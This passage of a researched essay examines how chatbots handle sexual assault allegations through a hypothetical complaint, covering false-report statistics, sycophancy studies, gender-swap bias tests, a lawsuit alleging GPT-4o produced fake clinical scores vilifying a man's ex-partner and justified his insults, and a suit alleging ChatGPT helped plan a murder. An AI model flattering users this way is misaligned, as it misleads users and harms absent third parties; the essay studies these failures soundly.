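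The research therefore supports a minimum false rate of a few per cent but no firm maximum. A true rate of 10% or 15% would be consistent with it. For half of the university reports to be false, 60 of the 80 unsettled ones would have to be false, and nobody has produced evidence that the number is close to that.

### Four things people call a false allegation

Saunders (2012) points out in *The Truth, the Half-truth, and Nothing Like the Truth* that the rate of false allegations depends on the definition of "false allegation". People use the phrase for at least four things.

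- **Deliberate fabrication.** The researchers behind *Motives for Filing a False Allegation of Rape* counted a Dutch case only if the complainant retracted and other evidence showed what had really happened. One woman said that a stranger had raped her in an alley. Security footage of the alley did not show her there, and she admitted that she had had consensual sex with her boyfriend and invented the rape because she feared her father.
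- **Honest mistake.** The complainant believes what she says, but her memory is wrong or the incident was not the offence she thinks it was. *Victimhood and Blame Dialectics in Culturally Diverse Male Students' Discussions* cites research suggesting that false accusations are often unintentional.
- **Wrong identification.** A rape happened, but someone else did it. Independent Institute's *Is it the new 1-in-4 statistic?*, an opinion piece, treats DNA tests that excluded suspects as the nearest thing to hard data on false accusations. Such a test can clear a man without showing that there was no rape, and it may have been the police who picked the wrong suspect.
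- **Unfounded report.** This is the police category, which mixes fabrications with truthful accounts of things that were not crimes.

If Colin reasonably believed that Ruth consented, he could be not guilty without any of these being true of her. If a chatbot answers "how many accusations are false?" with a single number, the user may read it as the share of complainants who lie or the share of accused people who are innocent, but the studies measured neither.

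### Beyond reports to the police

Ferguson and Malouff left out claims made to anyone other than the police. Ruth complained to her employer, so their estimate does not cover her complaint. We can't say whether the rate of false complaints is higher or lower at work than among police reports. Complaining to an employer takes less effort than going to the police, which could lead to more false complaints, but it also leads to more true ones from people who would never have gone to the police.

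Allegations in custody disputes differ even more from an adult's report of their own rape. A parent who makes an allegation may gain an advantage in court, which is a reason for caution. The parent may also be repeating what a child said, which leaves more room for honest misunderstanding. But abuse can also be the reason the parents separated. A false-allegation figure for adults who report their own rape can't be applied to these cases, and a chatbot should say so if a user tries.

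Comparisons with other crimes have a similar weakness. Nuzzo's blog post *False Rape Allegations in the United States, 2006-2010* gives false-allegation rates of 3.3% for murder, 0.95% for assault and 1.16% for all crimes, and says the rate for rape was higher. In a New York Times column, Bret Stephens wrote that false rape allegations were at least five times as common as false accusations of other crimes. Pacific Standard's *False Reports of Sexual Assault Are Rare* objected that the one study he cited used limited data. Police probably also question people who report burglaries less closely than people who report rapes, and so find fewer false reports of burglary.

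Some researchers reassure men by arguing that few false reports name a suspect. The Dutch woman, for instance, blamed a stranger who didn't exist. Papadimitriou and Nankivell reply that the share of false reports naming a suspect is as hard to establish as the overall rate of false reports. Advocates also point out that most victims never report. In Australia, about nine in ten sexual assaults go unreported (Minter, Carlisle and Coumarelos, 2021, *Chuck her on a lie detector*). Underreporting matters a great deal for estimating how much sexual violence there is, but it doesn't make any given report more likely to be true.

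### From a rate to a single case

A base rate is a reasonable starting point, and evidence about the case should then move it. Suppose investigators find a message that is ten times as likely to exist if Ruth's account is false as if it is true. Someone who started 95% confident in her account should drop to 66%, and someone who started at 85% should drop to 36%. Both starting points fit the research, but only the first person should still think her account is more likely true than false.

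Strong evidence in a particular case makes the overall rate of false allegations almost irrelevant. Once the Dutch police had the footage and the retraction, it no longer mattered how many other women had told the truth. Even an officer who believed that half of all complainants lie should have believed Marie after seeing O'Leary's photographs.

A chatbot that has read only Ruth's message has no such evidence, and it can't tell which general rate to use instead. Her complaint belongs to the group of all sexual assault complaints, but also to the smaller groups of complaints made at work, complaints about acquaintances and complaints the accused denies. Each group could have a different rate, and nobody has measured these rates well. The chatbot can tell Ruth that most reports are true, but it shouldn't turn that into "there is a 95% chance that Colin raped you."

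### Do people overestimate false reports?

Many people think false reports are common. Minter and colleagues cite a 2017 Australian survey of more than 17,500 people in which up to four in ten mistrusted women's reports of sexual violence in some contexts. In the 14 focus groups they then ran with 75 people, participants thought false allegations were common and started out suspicious, but very rarely concluded that an allegation was false. In a separate survey by the Australian broadcaster ABC, 70% of women but only 40% of men agreed that allegations are almost always true.

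Professionals are also suspicious of allegations. The 174 US officers surveyed for *Police Officers' Rape Myth Acceptance* gave very high estimates of false reporting. In *Study of informal reasoning in judicial agents in sexual aggression cases*, 196 judicial professionals estimated, on average, that 20% of complaints were false or unfounded. That is nearly four times Ferguson and Malouff's figure, but it includes unfounded complaints as well as false ones. It also did not differ significantly from 17.4%, which the researchers took as the upper limit of existing estimates.

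*Self-affirmation and False Allegations* suggests one reason people might overestimate how often allegations are false. They judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, and the press covers false allegations heavily. This explanation is plausible, but Papadimitriou and Nankivell are right that nobody can prove an overestimate without knowing the true rate. Someone who guesses 12% may be correct, though there is no good evidence for a guess of 50%.

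Public bodies have made the opposite mistake. After complaints from Nankivell, the ABC partly corrected articles that had called allegations "overwhelmingly" true. The Australian Institute of Family Studies withdrew a guide for police that had presented the 5% as the rate of all false allegations, though the institute notes that organizations classify reports differently. Minter and colleagues' report used to call false allegations "extremely rare"; it now calls them "rare" and adds that the 5% may be too low. A language model's training data probably contains the original claims many more times than the corrections.

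### What a chatbot should say

Suppose a user asks, "How many rape accusations are false?" A fair answer could be:

Nobody knows exactly what share of sexual assault reports are false. When researchers review police files, they usually find good evidence that 2% to 10% of the reports were false. The true share is probably higher, because many cases end without anyone establishing what happened, and researchers don't count those as false. Even researchers who criticize the low figures think most reports are true. These figures cover reports to the police, and they can't be used to determine whether a particular accusation is true.

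An AI would overcorrect if it answered, "Almost none. Studies show that at least 95% of accusations are true, so women should be believed." This answer counts every unsettled case as a true one. It also turns a statistic into a rule about whom to believe, which the user didn't ask for.

A 2006 review by the criminologist Philip Rumney listed estimates of how often allegations are false that ranged from 1.5% to 90%, but many of them rested on police classifications that nobody had checked. An AI would undercorrect if it answered, "Estimates range from 1.5% to 90%, so it could easily be half." That answer sounds neutral, but it gives all the estimates equal weight and makes every complainant look as likely to be lying as not.

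The fair answer suits a student writing an essay. Colin's sister may ask the same question while deciding whether to believe him. The last sentence matters most for her, so the chatbot could put it first. If Ruth asks, she may want to know whether anyone will believe her. The chatbot can give her the same facts more briefly, starting with the point that most reports are true, and then ask what she is worried about. It can change the order and length of the answer to suit the user, but it should give everyone the same numbers.

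No published study appears to have tested how chatbots answer this question. The closest is Peleg-Koriat and colleagues' *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), which looked for rape myths in chatbots' answers about intimate images shared without consent. Some of the models reproduced such myths, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. Wyer and Black's collection of old GPT-3 outputs includes a claim that the typical woman "will immediately accuse any man". A current model is more likely to fail by giving each user the figure they hope for. Researchers could easily check this by asking the question once as a man who says he has been falsely accused and once as a woman who fears that nobody will believe her, then comparing the figures.

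## What can an AI conclude from one person's account?

A chatbot can't work out what happened in Colin's flat from a general rate, so it has to base any conclusion about that night on what Ruth types. Her account is evidence, but investigators look beyond the first account they hear, and a chatbot can't take most of the steps they would take next.

### What the chatbot doesn't have

When Ruth writes, the chatbot hasn't heard from Colin and can't tell from her message what he would say. He might agree with nearly everything she says and deny only that she told him to stop, or he might say that they never had sex. An investigator would look for different evidence in each case.

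The chatbot has no documents either, unless Ruth pastes them in. She might share the messages that she and Colin exchanged the next morning, but she decides which ones, and the chatbot can't check whether the thread is complete. It can ask her questions, but it can't compare her answers with anyone else's, and a question such as "How much did you drink?" may sound like blame. It should ask a question only if the answer would change the help it gives her.

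The chatbot also can't check who is typing. The message may come from Ruth, from a friend who heard the story from her, or from Colin, who wants to see how her complaint will sound. Someone who has abused a partner may describe himself as the victim, and may sincerely believe it, so a chatbot that believes whoever reports harm will believe him too.

Even an honest narrator can change how a dispute looks. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives two versions of one family quarrel. In the first, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the second, the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers and asks whether she was wrong not to cook for the children first. The two versions don't contradict each other, and each narrator was judged not to be at fault.

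### Three questions in one message

Ruth's message raises three questions: whether the events happened as she describes, whether they would be wrong if they did happen, and what she should do now. Users rarely separate these questions, and a chatbot that answers all three at once ends up judging whether the account is true.

A chatbot can say plainly whether the conduct a user describes would be wrong, without evidence that it happened. If Ruth told Colin to stop and he had sex with her anyway, he did her a serious wrong, and neither the drinking nor the kiss makes it her fault. Whether it was also a crime is a separate legal question. If Colin writes that Ruth told him to stop but he carried on because she had kissed him earlier, the chatbot can likewise tell him that this was wrong without hearing her version.

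Much of the practical advice doesn't depend on the facts either. Ruth can see a doctor, keep her messages and ask a support service what reporting would involve. Those steps are worth taking whether her account is 95% or 30% likely to be accurate, and they harm nobody if it is wrong. Colin can read his employer's disciplinary procedure, keep his own messages and avoid contacting Ruth about the complaint, which is sensible whether or not he assaulted her.

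Some steps do depend on what happened. If Ruth wants to post Colin's name in the office chat, or his manager wants to dismiss him that afternoon, a conditional answer isn't enough, because either step would harm Colin even if the allegation turned out to be false. Before either step, someone who can hear both Ruth and Colin has to decide what happened.

Conditional answers also fail when the user's description already judges the other person. If a man writes that his girlfriend is "manipulative" and asks whether manipulation is wrong, the answer is yes, but that doesn't show whether she is manipulative. The chatbot can ask what she did. If he says she asked him to see a doctor, it can respond to that instead of the label.

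This care has a drawback, because "if what you say is true" may sound to Ruth like an accusation, for the reason Bolinger gives about reminders of the presumption of innocence. "What you describe" keeps the answer tied to her account without sounding doubtful.

### Do the usual signs of honesty help?

Listeners who can't check an account often judge how it sounds. They look at whether the story is consistent and detailed, how soon the person reported it, how upset they seem, and whether they stayed in touch with the accused. A cue like these counts against an account only if it is more common in false accounts than in true ones, and the larger the difference, the more it should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of people who make a false report wait at least a week, and that 60% of people who make a true one do. A listener who was 90% confident in an account should drop to 88%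 after learning of the delay.

Jurors seem to give late reporting too much weight. *The Perfect Victim* (Habba, Keydar and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which juries took late reporting and inconsistencies as signs of a false allegation. But true reports are often late too.

Inconsistency deserves more attention, but how much depends on the kind. Trauma can leave gaps in memory, and people tell a story differently to a friend than to a police officer. Habba and colleagues describe a mismatch between the consistency that rules of evidence demand and the way sexual assault affects its victims. Lynnwood police mistakenly treated inconsistencies in Marie's account as a sign that she was lying. A conflict with an independent record, such as the security footage in the Dutch case, is much stronger evidence that an account is wrong. A chatbot usually reads a single telling and has no such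 record.

The amount of detail in a typed message is a poor guide to whether the account is true. Ruth had been drinking and may honestly remember little, while someone inventing a story has time to add details and can even ask another chatbot for them. Emotion is also a poor guide because, according to research that Habba and colleagues cite, people find complainants less credible both when they are not visibly distressed and when they are "too" upset.

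Later contact has many explanations. Ruth works with Colin, so she may answer his emails on Monday, or be friendly to him to avoid a scene. The content of her messages matters more than the fact that she sent them. An investigator could fairly ask her about a message saying that she had enjoyed the night, though she might have an answer.

These cues are just as weak when they favour the complainant. Habba and colleagues studied how judges explained their view of complainants' testimony in 855 Israeli sexual offence verdicts. Legal experts and law students sorted a sample of sentences from the verdicts into eight categories. In the largest category, with 27.1% of the sentences, the judge found the complainant clear, simple and authentic. In another 9%, the judge believed her because she did not seem vengeful or did not seem to be making a false allegation. These made up about 15% of the sentences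 in which the judge found her credible.

Habba and colleagues see a rape myth behind such praise. A judge who believes a woman because she isn't vengeful seems to assume that complainants often lie for revenge and that she is an exception. A complainant who is furious with the man she accuses would fail the same test. In some of these sentences, though, the judge may have been responding, as required, to a defence claim that the woman wanted revenge. The annotators mostly classified sentences without reading the surrounding text, so they could not always tell whether this was the case. For the finer categories, an annotator matched the majority's choice only 54% of the time on average.

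A chatbot can make the same mistake while trying to be kind. If it tells Ruth it believes her because her account is clear and she has no reason to lie, it implies that a confused or angry user would deserve less belief.

### Language models as lie detectors

Even if a model picks up signs of lying that people miss, it may also mistake true statements for lies. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, played various personas and judged whether people in video or audio recordings were lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one experiment the model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements.

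Those two figures average about 53%, close to chance, but the model would do worse in practice because it called most people liars and most people tell the truth. If one speaker in ten were lying, it would be right only 26% of the time. Its verdicts would also be almost worthless as evidence, because a verdict of "lying" would raise the chance that the speaker is lying only from 10% to 10.6%.

Markowitz and Levine saw a similarly sharp drop in accuracy in another experiment. They used interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy, but when they gave the model a realistic mix of liars and honest speakers, it was right only 15.9% of the time.

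The model's bias also depended on the setting. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the people to be lying. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, it judged 71.7% of the statements true, and its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%. If half of those statements were true, it recognized about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. So a model might judge the same complaint differently if a human resources officer pasted it in and asked for a credibility assessment than if Ruth described it in conversation. The experiments didn't test that, but the difference between settings is large enough to make it a real risk.

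Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind current models, and none of these recordings was a report of an assault. A newer model may well be better at comparing an account with messages, timetables and earlier statements, but given only Ruth's message, it still has just two paragraphs to work with. It can also learn little from people about this task. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, the study's preprint, reports that people's accuracy in decades of such experiments is only slightly better than chance. A chatbot should not tell Ruth that it can see she is being honest, or tell Colin's manager that her complaint shows signs of deception.

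### Why the user usually wins

In conversation, a model is more likely to take its user's side than to call the user a liar. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In every case the readers had blamed the person who wrote the post, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models told that person they were not at fault.

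The readers had heard only one side too, so their votes are an imperfect standard. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. Seven models were given 200 posts from the same forum, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as the user's own message. When a model had criticized the narrator, it withheld that criticism from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Models much less often criticized the user after sparing the narrator. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions but not on the user's.

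Li and colleagues then told the models how the user had been feeling. The models withheld criticism more often when the user was lonely (by 12.9 percentage points on average) or distressed (by 10.3). Ruth and Colin are both likely to be distressed when they write, so each would be less likely to hear anything unwelcome.

In the most recent measurements, from November 2026, Klem and Peters tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek would clear both parties to the same dispute. They used 1,000 disputes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of sycophancy, and told each one once from each side. The quarrel over dinner was one of them. DeepSeek told both parties that they were not at fault in 82.3% of disputes through the interface for software developers, but in 43.0% through the public app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. Klem and Peters cite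 a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on developer interfaces, so the published rates may be a poor guide to what Ruth and Colin would see.

A model that clears both parties isn't always flattering them, because the mother's account and her child's may each justify clearing the person who gave it. The models in this test also had to choose one of two labels, so they could not reply that they would need to hear from the other person. Some of the measured sycophancy may therefore come from models taking each account at face value. Either way, both people leave with a verdict in their favour.

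That verdict can change how they act. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. But they trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers as better. Its answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

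The study used fairly low-stakes conflicts, and one of its measures doesn't apply to rape. Being less willing to apologize is a bad result after a quarrel over dinner, but if Colin raped Ruth, she has nothing to apologize for. The growth in certainty is the more relevant finding, because neither Ruth nor Colin gains any evidence by talking to a chatbot.

When a model agrees with the user, the direction of its error depends on who is typing. It overcorrects if Ruth is angry and calls Colin a rapist, and it undercorrects if Colin says that Ruth consented and regretted it later. If Ruth blames herself and writes that she probably led Colin on, the model leaves the blame on her. In the forum posts whose writers were at fault, ChatGPT accepted the writer's framing 29.9 points more often in the app than through the developer interface.

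A model can't fix this by refusing to comment. Li and colleagues found that, on posts about controversial opinions, models often stopped disagreeing and took no position when they were told the user was distressed. With an allegation, a model is right to take no position on what happened. But if Colin himself describes ignoring a "no", staying neutral about that would be the same evasion, even if it looks like respect for the presumption of innocence.

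### The stalking suit against OpenAI

In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that a chatbot turned her former partner's account of their break-up into dozens of clinical-style reports. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) alleges that he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret the break-up and assign blame.

One report allegedly accused Doe of "gaslighting" and called her attempts to get him help "weaponized concern". Another gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. A third scored her on twelve dimensions of behaviour. The reports looked like professional work, but used a citation style that doesn't exist. Doe says he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

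If the complaint is accurate, both scores came from his description of himself and of her. The numbers added no information to that description, but they made the result look like a measurement to people who had not seen the conversation. He also presented himself as the injured party, so a rule of believing whoever reports harm would have favoured him.

The model could have responded to his distress without assessing Doe, and it could have criticized conduct that he himself had described. The complaint alleges that the model instead justified his insults to her as a "strategic move" to protect them both.

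Readers of the complaint also have only one side's account. Edelson PC acknowledges in a footnote that Doe had no direct access to the chat logs and that the allegations rest partly on documents the man sent her and his own descriptions of the conversations. It is therefore unclear what he typed to get the reports. The complaint also cites a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a warning sign. Law professor Eugene Volokh suggests in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the title probably refers to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, though he calls this guesswork.

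By the time Doe sued, prosecutors had charged the man with four felonies, including making bomb threats, and a court had found him incompetent to stand trial. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. That temporary order did not decide whether the allegations were true. The press does not appear to have reported the outcome of the May hearing. Volokh objects that the man was not a party to the case, so the court restricted his access to ChatGPT without hearing him.

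Doe also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. Such a ban would cover the scores. If a court read it broadly, it might also stop a chatbot from telling a frightened user that the behaviour she describes is controlling. A narrower rule would let the model assess the conduct a user describes, but not diagnose or score the absent person.

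In a later suit, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusion that he was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. His claims remain allegations too. A model could not have established from her messages alone whether he abused her, but refusing to help kill him would not have depended on the answer.

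## Do language models treat accusers and accused people alike?

Because of sycophancy, Ruth and Colin may each get an answer that favours them. A chatbot may also treat them differently for reasons that don't depend on who is typing, such as their gender. Nobody can tell from a single conversation, because a harsh answer to Colin may only be a response to what he wrote. Researchers therefore use a counterfactual swap test, in which they change one feature of a case, keep the rest the same, and see whether the answer changes.

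### How a swap test works

For Ruth's complaint, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a case and fix the question, such as "Was Colin at fault?"
2. Make a copy that differs in one feature. Colin becomes Colleen, and "he" becomes "she" wherever it refers to Colin. The drinks, the kiss and the word "stop" stay.
3. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, so that it can't compare them.
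4. Ask about each version several times, because a model can answer the same text differently from one run to the next.
5. Repeat this with many cases, and count the changed verdicts separately for each direction.

Direction matters because some verdicts will change by chance. Suppose the model blames the accused only in the male version in *b* pairs, and only in the female version in *c* pairs. Across *N* pairs, the net effect of making the accused a man is

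(*b* − *c*) / *N*.

Random changes are equally likely in either direction, so they mostly cancel out in this figure, but they increase the total number of changes. McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would produce if both directions were equally likely.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a quarrel. When a model judged the same post again, its verdict changed by chance 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. So if a gender swap changes one verdict in ten, that would suggest bias only if the changes mostly went in the same direction.

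The wording of the task had an even larger effect. Verdicts matched just 67.6% of the time across prompts that differed only in whether the verdict or the explanation came first, or in where the instructions appeared. A bias found with one prompt may be weaker or stronger in an ordinary conversation.

### Which differences would be unfair

A different answer is fair if the swapped feature is relevant to the question. English law defines rape as penetration with a penis, so a woman who forces a man to have sex commits a different offence, and a chatbot should tell him so. It might mention emergency contraception to Ruth but not to a man. Neither difference is a reason to believe Ruth more or less than the man.

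The fact that men commit most sexual assaults does not by itself justify a harsher view of accused men, because more assaults by men also lead to more true accusations against them. A difference in the share of false accusations against men and women would matter, but nobody has measured that well.

Researchers need to swap each party's gender separately. A model might judge women who behave badly more leniently, or it might judge anyone who treats a woman badly more harshly. Both biases favour women, and a test that only compares a man accused by a woman with a woman accused by a man can't distinguish between them. *The biased co-counsel*, the study with ChatGPT as a defence lawyer, varied only the accuser.

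Race has no bearing on whether Colin assaulted Ruth, so any consistent difference in a model's answers when only race changes is unfair. Fame is harder to test. If a researcher replaces Colin with a real film star, the model may draw on what it has read about him, which would change the evidence as well as the level of fame. Researchers can avoid this by using an invented celebrity.

A researcher can also swap which party is the user. Ruth and Colin need different help, so the model should offer them different things, but it should give both the same assessment of the evidence. To test this, the researcher must include both accounts in both conversations. Otherwise the facts change with the narrator, as they did in the quarrel about the mother who went out without making dinner.

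### Does gender change who gets the blame?

In the largest test of this kind, Sharma and colleagues took 11,270 posts from the same Reddit forum, each describing the poster's conflict with one other person. They used GPT-4o to rewrite every post in four versions: two men, two women, a male poster in conflict with a woman, and a female poster in conflict with a man. Four models then decided whether the poster was at fault, which included cases where the model blamed everyone.

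In one post, the narrator refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and student debt. All four models cleared the narrator when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. In the girlfriend version, GPT-5 mini found both of them at fault and criticized the narrator for putting pressure on her career decisions.

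The table gives the results for the whole set. The odds of blame are the chance that the model blames the poster divided by the chance that it doesn't. A change counts as favouring women if the model blames the poster only when the poster is a man, or only when the other person is a woman.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame when the poster is a woman | Odds of blame when the other person is a woman |
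|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |

Some of these changes are noise. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini about the same version five times, its answers matched its majority verdict only 90% to 93% of the time. But the changes favoured women in every model, which noise can't explain.

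The other person's gender mattered more than the poster's, although the models were judging only the poster. In a follow-up on 15% of the posts, the models rated the other person on several ten-point scales. They gave a woman about half a point more sympathy than a man in the same story, and rated her as more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict. In most of the models, larger shifts in sympathy and reasonableness went with changed verdicts, though this doesn't establish that sympathy caused the verdicts to change.

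### Why a ninefold effect changes so few verdicts

GPT-5 mini judged 22,532 usable pairs in which only the other person's gender changed. In 2,263 of them it blamed the poster only when the other person was a woman, and in 447 only when the other person was a man. The net effect is

(2,263 − 447) / 22,532 = 8.1%.

Making the other person a woman raised the share of blamed posters by about eight percentage points, but the verdict stayed the same in 88% of the pairs. Changing the poster's own gender had a net effect of only 1.6%. Pooling both gender swaps gives a net effect of 4.8%.

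The eight-point difference and the ninefold effect look inconsistent because they measure different things. GPT-5 mini blamed 14% of male posters when the other person was a man and 23% when the other person was a woman. The odds of blame less than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.30. The ninefold figure comes from a regression that estimates how the odds change for a single post. It gives each post its own baseline because some narrators plainly behaved worse than others.

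For most posts, multiplying the odds by nine makes no visible difference. At the regression's average starting point, the swap raises GPT-5 mini's chance of blaming the poster from roughly 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 1,900. The swap matters a great deal for borderline posts, where it would raise a 25% chance of blame to 75%, but GPT-5 mini treated few posts as borderline.

Readers need both figures because the two can rank models differently. Qwen-32B had the smallest odds ratio for the other person's gender, 2.7, but the largest net effect, 9.4%, because more of its verdicts were borderline enough for gender to change them.

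A contested allegation is closer to a borderline post than to a clear one, so the average of eight points may understate what could happen to Colin. The ninefold figure may overstate it, because that figure depends on the regression's assumptions about how posts differ. The raw counts give a ratio of about five to one. When Sharma and colleagues left out romantic partners, for whom a gender swap also changes whether the couple is straight or gay, the odds ratios fell to between 2 and 4. Those lower figures fit Ruth and Colin better because they are colleagues.

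The test also can't show which of two verdicts is right. The forum's readers had blamed the poster in 32.5% of the posts where GPT-5 mini did so only when the other person was a woman, compared with 16.6% of the posts where its verdict never changed. So in some cases the harsher verdict may have been right, and the model's mistake may have been to excuse the same conduct towards a man. However, the readers may share the models' bias, so their verdicts are not a reliable check.

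Three features of the study limit how far its results apply to allegations. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of readers' votes agreed, but people disagree about contested allegations almost by definition. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, so the filter probably hides some of the effect. The posts also describe everyday disputes, such as one about a partner who leaves dried contact lenses on the floor. Finally, the poster usually admits what he did and asks whether it was wrong, while Colin denies the allegation.

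The last limitation is that a model rewrote the posts. In some posts it had to change more than pronouns, for instance by moving a pregnancy from one character to another. In an audit of 50 rewrites, the text conveyed the other person's intended gender every time but the poster's intended gender only 92% of the time. Such errors slightly reduce the measured effect of the poster's gender, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two roles.

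### When the conduct is serious

Two other studies come closer to abuse. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,298 scenarios in which the user describes their own bad behaviour, such as diverting shared money or invading a partner's privacy. Each scenario has one version that opens "I am a man" and another that opens "I am a woman". Ten models replied in free text, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, then rated how much blame each reply contained. The gaps between men and women were much the same when GPT-5.4 rated the replies instead. In conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4, the most recent OpenAI model tested, did so for 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women.

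In public disputes the average gap was only 6 points, which may partly reflect the study's design. The scenarios about partners changed both people's genders, so that a man who wronged his girlfriend became a woman who wronged her boyfriend, while the public ones changed only the narrator's. The smaller gap fits what Sharma and colleagues found about the other person's gender, although the public disputes also had different subjects, which could also explain it.

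The gap shrank as the conduct became more serious but did not disappear. A model might therefore treat men and women who admit to rape more equally than men and women who admit to reading someone's messages. This should not reassure Colin much, because an allegation can be both very serious and very uncertain, and Si and colleagues did not vary the uncertainty. He also can't count on better models to solve the problem, because in tests on a family of small Qwen models, the gap was wider in the larger ones, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

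In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 Reddit posts by people who described being treated badly in a relationship. They made four versions of each post with different genders and asked four models whether the post described abuse by a partner. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Woman describes a man | Man describes a man | Man describes a woman | Woman describes a woman |
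|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 16.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 35.5% | 31.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 36.3% | 30.6% | 40.1% |

All four models recognized abuse less often when a man described a woman than when a woman described a man. The gap was 4.0 points for the GPT model, whose version the paper names inconsistently, 3.4 points for Grok, and less than one point for Gemini and Llama. Prama and colleagues conclude that male victims need stronger evidence for the models to recognize abuse. However, GPT and Grok recognized abuse as often when a man described a male partner as when a woman did. In those two models, the gap seems to depend more on the accused person being a woman than on the victim being a man.

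Nobody established which posts described actual abuse, so a higher rate is not necessarily better. The Gemini figures for male couples and female couples are identical to two decimal places on all ten measures in the study, which looks like a copying error.

The gender of the person who was not narrating had the stronger effect in Sharma and colleagues' study, where the models judged the narrator, and in two of the four models in Prama and colleagues' study, where the narrator was the victim. None of the studies tested this pattern. The reason may be grammatical. A narrator is "I" throughout and may mention their gender only once, but the other person is "he" or "she" in almost every sentence. If this is right, a chatbot would respond mainly to Colin's being a man when it reads Ruth's message and mainly to Ruth's being a woman when it reads his, so the stereotype would count against him in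 both cases.

### Leaning towards belief and still acquitting

None of those tests gave a model a denial to weigh. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) did, by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on people. It gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial, with testimony, opening and closing statements, and jury instructions. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and how long they waited to come forward (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

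On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 63.56%, above the 58.82% that human participants had given. But they returned a guilty verdict only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still acquit, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof than people did.

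We can roughly estimate how confident each group had to be to convict by assuming that its estimates followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread. The cutoff is about 74% for the models, with 21% of their estimates above it, and just under 60% for the human jurors, with 49% above it. People seem to have convicted at a level of confidence far below "beyond reasonable doubt", while the models were somewhat stricter.

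The spread of the estimates also affects how often each group would convict. The human estimates had a standard deviation of 22 to 32 points, depending on the version of the trial, compared with about 12 for the models, and a larger share of the people were nearly certain of guilt. If both groups had convicted only above 90%, and the human standard deviation were 27 points, about 12% of the human verdicts would have been guilty, compared with fewer than 2% of the models', even though the models' average estimate was higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates varied the least, staying so close to 62% that it would acquit almost every time under any demanding threshold.

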